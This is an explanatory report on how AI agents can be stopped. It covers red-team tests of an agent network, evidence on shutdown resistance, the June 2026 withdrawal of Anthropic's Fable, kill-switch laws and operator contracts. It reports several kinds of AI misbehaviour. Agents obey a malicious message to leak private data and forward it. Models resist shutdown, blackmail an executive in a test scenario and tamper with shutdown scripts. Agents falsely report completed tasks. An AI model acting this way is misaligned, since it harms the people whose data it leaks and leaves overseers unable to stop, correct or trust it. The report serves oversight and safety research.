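Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. In one test, agents received a malicious message with a request to hand over private data and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group received it and complied. The message then kept circulating among them for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

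A stop order could presumably spread from agent to agent just as readily, and with as little checking. But a relay in which each agent picks one successor would be unreliable. If each agent had a 5% chance of dropping the order, it would reach the end of a 100-agent chain only 0.6% of the time. The gossip method described earlier avoids this because each agent contacts several others.

Another test is relevant to who should be able to call for a stop. The researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another was acting suspiciously. In response, 42 agents posted 299 comments, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. In a third test, three fake accounts vouched for one another and deceived many agents that tried to verify a request. If agents could vote to shut down a suspect,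 an attacker might need to persuade only the first few. However, a small fraction of the agents adopted habits that limited the spread of attacks.

### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to drawing broad conclusions from the math experiment. It covered a single task with nothing important at stake, most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise finds only weak evidence of self-preservation. Both studies it reviews used artificial crises. In Anthropic's study, models in a fictional company faced decommissioning, and Perez reports that leading models blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. But in that scenario a model could protect its goal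 only through harmful action, so it may just have been solving the problem it was given.

ShutdownMod answers part of this objection, because its agents were doing ordinary programming and faced no invented crisis. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI judges to rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while the two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98. The 1.4% failure rate in the developers' sessions is therefore probably the best available estimate for everyday work, at least in programming. It is far below the rates in the math experiment, which supports Thorstad's view that the math results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

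Artificial tests can also understate the problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's researchers thought their results might understate it for this reason. None of these experiments covers an agent that prevents the stop order from being given. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ordering a stop would count as fully compliant in their test.

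How much this matters depends on the claim. Thorstad asks whether AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened humanity, and these experiments can hardly settle that. A marketplace operator only needs to know whether it can count on every agent to stop when told. It can't, because agents have failed to stop during routine work and some ignored requests to pause in July 2026.

### Stopping the program around the model

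Perez concludes that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, because even a firm instruction is only one of the inputs that affect what the model does. In the benchmark trials in ShutdownMod, the program around the model acted as such a control by recording the commands that noncompliant agents issued without running them. In the Microsoft test, none of the agents ended the loop, which stopped only when it reached the limits on actions.

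An outside control also works on agents that don't announce a refusal. In the ShutdownMod runs without a signature check, 77% of the agents that failed to stop kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who waited for an objection would have missed them. Thorstad also argues that the proposed methods for building agents that accept shutdown make them perform worse. Revoking a credential doesn't affect the model's performance.

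However, the agent must not be able to tamper with the control. The models in the math experiment could interfere with the shutdown because its script was in their working environment. Ash could edit its own operating instructions, so Ash, or someone impersonating its owner, could have deleted a stop rule stored there.

### Where cooperation still helps

An agent that loses access in the middle of a job can't cancel its orders or tell anyone what it has promised. Its operator can reconstruct some of this from logs, but the agent can usually list its unfinished work much faster. Most agents will probably provide this list if asked, since nearly 99% of the requests in the developers' sessions succeeded.

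The operator can use that cooperation without depending on it by giving the agent a short, fixed period before the cut-off, as in a category 1 stop. During that period, the program could block every action except cancellations and refunds, and prompt the agent to list its open commitments and sub-agents. An agent with a finished fix to submit, as Kimi K3 had, could put the fix on the list for a person to handle.

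The wording of a stop message affects how often agents obey it. In the Terminal-Bench runs without a signature check, agents failed to stop 31% of the time when the stated reason was a token budget, and 3% when it was an emergency halt requested by a human overseer. The operator should also compare the agent's list with the program's logs, because Shapira and colleagues found that several agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

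## Laws and agreements on who may order a stop

An operator can cut off its own agent when the agent ignores a stop message. It can stop another company's agents only with that company's consent or the help of someone with legal power over that company. Few governments have laws that grant this power specifically for AI. When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad.

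### The withdrawal of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on the evening of June 11 that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards.

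Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order did not specify the security concern. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

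The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking only the technique that Amazon had found would have been a much narrower stop. Anthropic later did this with a new filter, but the filter was not ready on June 12 and would not have satisfied an order defined by nationality. The government's position is that it tried the narrower route first. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused.

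The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never the model. The essay calls the view that it does "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which they have not traditionally covered. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Anthropic complied, and the letter had threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department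 Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

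Other objections concerned procedure. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

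The models came back in stages. A letter of June 26 let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, but Fable stayed barred (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. By then the new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Starting with a small group was sensible, but nobody had published the conditions for a return in advance, and in the June 26 letter the commerce secretary reserved the right to change the terms.

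### What happened to customers' agents

Companies that had built products on Fable got a few hours' notice at most. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and kept Anthropic's other models running. The reseller APIYI warned customers in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) that requests to Fable would return an error. Cosmic, a software company, automatically moved its customers' agents to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that they had no downtime. The agents stayed on Opus until their owners switched them back.

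Withdrawing a shared model therefore stops only the agents that have no substitute, at whatever step they have reached. In the purchase described earlier, a buyer's agent that lost its model at second 9 would have left a payment pending with no way to cancel it. Agents with a substitute carry on, which protects ordinary customers, but if the government had been trying to stop harmful agents, the automatic switch would have defeated the order. An order to withdraw a model should specify whether agents may continue on a different one. Operators also need to repeat their safety tests after a switch, because models differ greatly in how they respond to stop messages.

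The withdrawal also took Mythos away from people who were using it to defend computer systems, including some in allied countries. A broad stop has this drawback even when the reason for it is sound.

### What the laws allow

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or similar means, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must build this in. Under Article 26(5), the company using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Perez notes that no public authority may operate the stop control. A purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

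The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This could make the model unavailable to agents across the EU, but the regulatory procedure was not designed to end an intrusion within the hour.

In the United States, representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to take four measures:

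- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning sabotage of a shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitors, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

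A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it, even after a company has fixed the problem.

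The bill would probably not have authorized the June order, because nobody had reported an incident of the kind it lists. Whether it would have covered the July intrusion is less clear, because it excludes events during structured testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents were being tested, but they had left that environment and were attacking a real company. Even if the bill applied, the secretary could have sent an order only to the company responsible, and until July 20 neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew which company that was. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the main intrusion lasted three days.

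These powers differ in who holds them and when they apply:

| Text | Who may order a stop | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company using the system | It has reason to think the system poses a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate |
| South Korea, informatization law | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
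| Vietnam, AI law | The competent state agency | After a serious incident |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |

Korea's version spreads the power to order a stop across the whole central government, and the recipient of an order may refuse it for good cause. Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because no dedicated body supports it.

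The American bill had not become law by the autumn. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee, although Lieu had called in August for Congress to pass it within the year. On November 12, Feldgoise and colleagues still treated kill-switch requirements as proposals. They linked to two other bills in Congress, one in the Senate and one from Representative Kean, and to an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

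### How rare are stopping rules, and stops?

Perez surveyed forty texts that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's) provide for halting a system in operation. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. In their policies on advanced models, the companies promise at most to delay or withhold a model, not to halt one that is already running.

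Perez counts thirteen American chatbot statutes separately, and none has the kind of stopping requirement he was looking for. Counting them as one entry, as his chart does, would make the proportion seven of 28. The survey also leaves out laws that were not written for AI, such as the export controls that took Fable offline. Governments may therefore have more power to stop AI than the survey suggests, though not under rules designed for that purpose.

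He also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under instructions he had fixed beforehand, and he resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. He then removed cases in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

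The other 241 stopped in various ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off in the system | 32 |

In 632 of the 972 cases without a stop, Perez judged that one was possible in principle but that either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, technology was missing more often than authority, in 30 cases compared with five. These 30 cases suggest only weakly that legal authority alone may not be enough to stop agents, because 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about agent networks in particular.

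The 80% figure also has limitations. The database collects failures, so a quick stop that prevented harm may never appear in it. Some harms, such as a car crash, were over before anyone could have intervened, and withdrawing a product afterward did not count as a stop. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law, which raises the legal share considerably.

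### What operators could agree in advance

Operators could agree by contract to shut down their agents together, without waiting for legislation. Stock exchanges have a similar duty to halt together, but theirs is imposed by regulators. A contract would bind only the companies that sign it, but it could cover operators in several countries and settle details in advance that an official would otherwise have to work out during the emergency.

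| Term | What the operators would settle | What happened without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts | Who answers at any hour and may stop that company's agents | OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer |
| Response plan | Who closes which stop point, and whom they warn | Salesloft took nearly three hours to attribute its lost connections to Salesforce's decision |
| Shared logs | What each company records, for how long, and who may search it | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence a week after the intrusion ended |
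| Resuming | Who approves a restart, and on what evidence | OpenAI restarted its tests after checking the server but not the agents |

The plan also needs drills that use real messages and include the restart. A contact list is out of date as soon as someone on it changes jobs, and a drill is the easiest way to find out. Shared logs are harder to agree on because they may expose customers' data or business secrets. Companies could instead keep their own logs and promise to search them for clues that another member sends.

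Operators would also need to agree on what counts as serious. Anthropic has begun drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but only for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have narrowed the dispute in June, when the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same report. A similar scale for agents might score how fast the harm is spreading and whether anyone can reverse it.

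### Who pays for a false stop?

Liability affects how readily a company orders a stop. Suppose operator A suspects an attack. If the attack is real and nobody stops the agents, A will lose $2 million and the other operators $8 million. A false stop would cost A $50,000 and the others $450,000. Using the rule from the discussion of railways, the group as a whole does best if A stops the network whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 4.8%. A's own interest depends on who pays:

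| If the stop turns out to be false | A gains by stopping when the chance exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone bears their own losses | 2.4% |
| A pays all the others' losses | 20% |
| A pays $50,000 toward the others' losses | 4.8% |

With no liability, A stops the network too readily. Full liability is worse in this example, because A would pay the whole cost of a mistake but get only a fifth of the benefit of a correct stop. Making A pay a modest share of the cost of a mistake aligns its interest with the group's. Real companies will not know these figures precisely, so a simpler contract might set a fixed fee for a false stop and reserve full liability for stops ordered without reasonable cause.

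Without a contract, it is uncertain whether a company may even block another company's agents. Perez expects such disputes to draw on older cases about automated programs. In 2000, a US court ordered a company to stop sending its program through eBay's website. But when LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from collecting data from its site, courts ordered LinkedIn to lift the block while the case continued. LinkedIn prevailed more than five years after the dispute began, largely because of its terms of use. A marketplace should therefore state in its terms that it may suspend any agent, and on what grounds.

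### Should one authority be able to stop everyone?

Lieu and Moran want a single official to hold the power to order a stop, and so does Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". The best argument for giving a public official this power is that contracts don't bind the operators most likely to cause trouble. A company also has a commercial interest in keeping its product running, and Sacks accused Anthropic of putting that interest first.

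Some critics of how the government used this power still support it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the White House needs to be able to take a model offline for a good reason, but he thought its reason in June was poor. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safeguards against political favoritism.

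The main objection to such powers is that they could be abused, and the June order gave critics an example. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves a political motive, but a secret letter that stated no evidence made one hard to rule out. Published grounds, quick court review and an expiry date would help guard against abuse. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date for orders.

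A central authority would also be a single point of failure. Someone who forged its order or deceived its staff could stop every company's agents at once, and if its staff didn't respond, a needed stop might never happen. Perez wants a public emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services, but he argues that no single kill switch can govern agents spread across many companies. He would also require companies to keep a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent, with backup channels in case one fails.

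Foreign operators are another difficulty, and courts disagree about how far orders to internet companies should reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. Fable did have a kind of chokepoint, because it ran on servers that Anthropic could close to everyone, so the US government could cut off customers in allied countries within hours. It could not have done the same to a foreign company running a downloaded model on its own machines.
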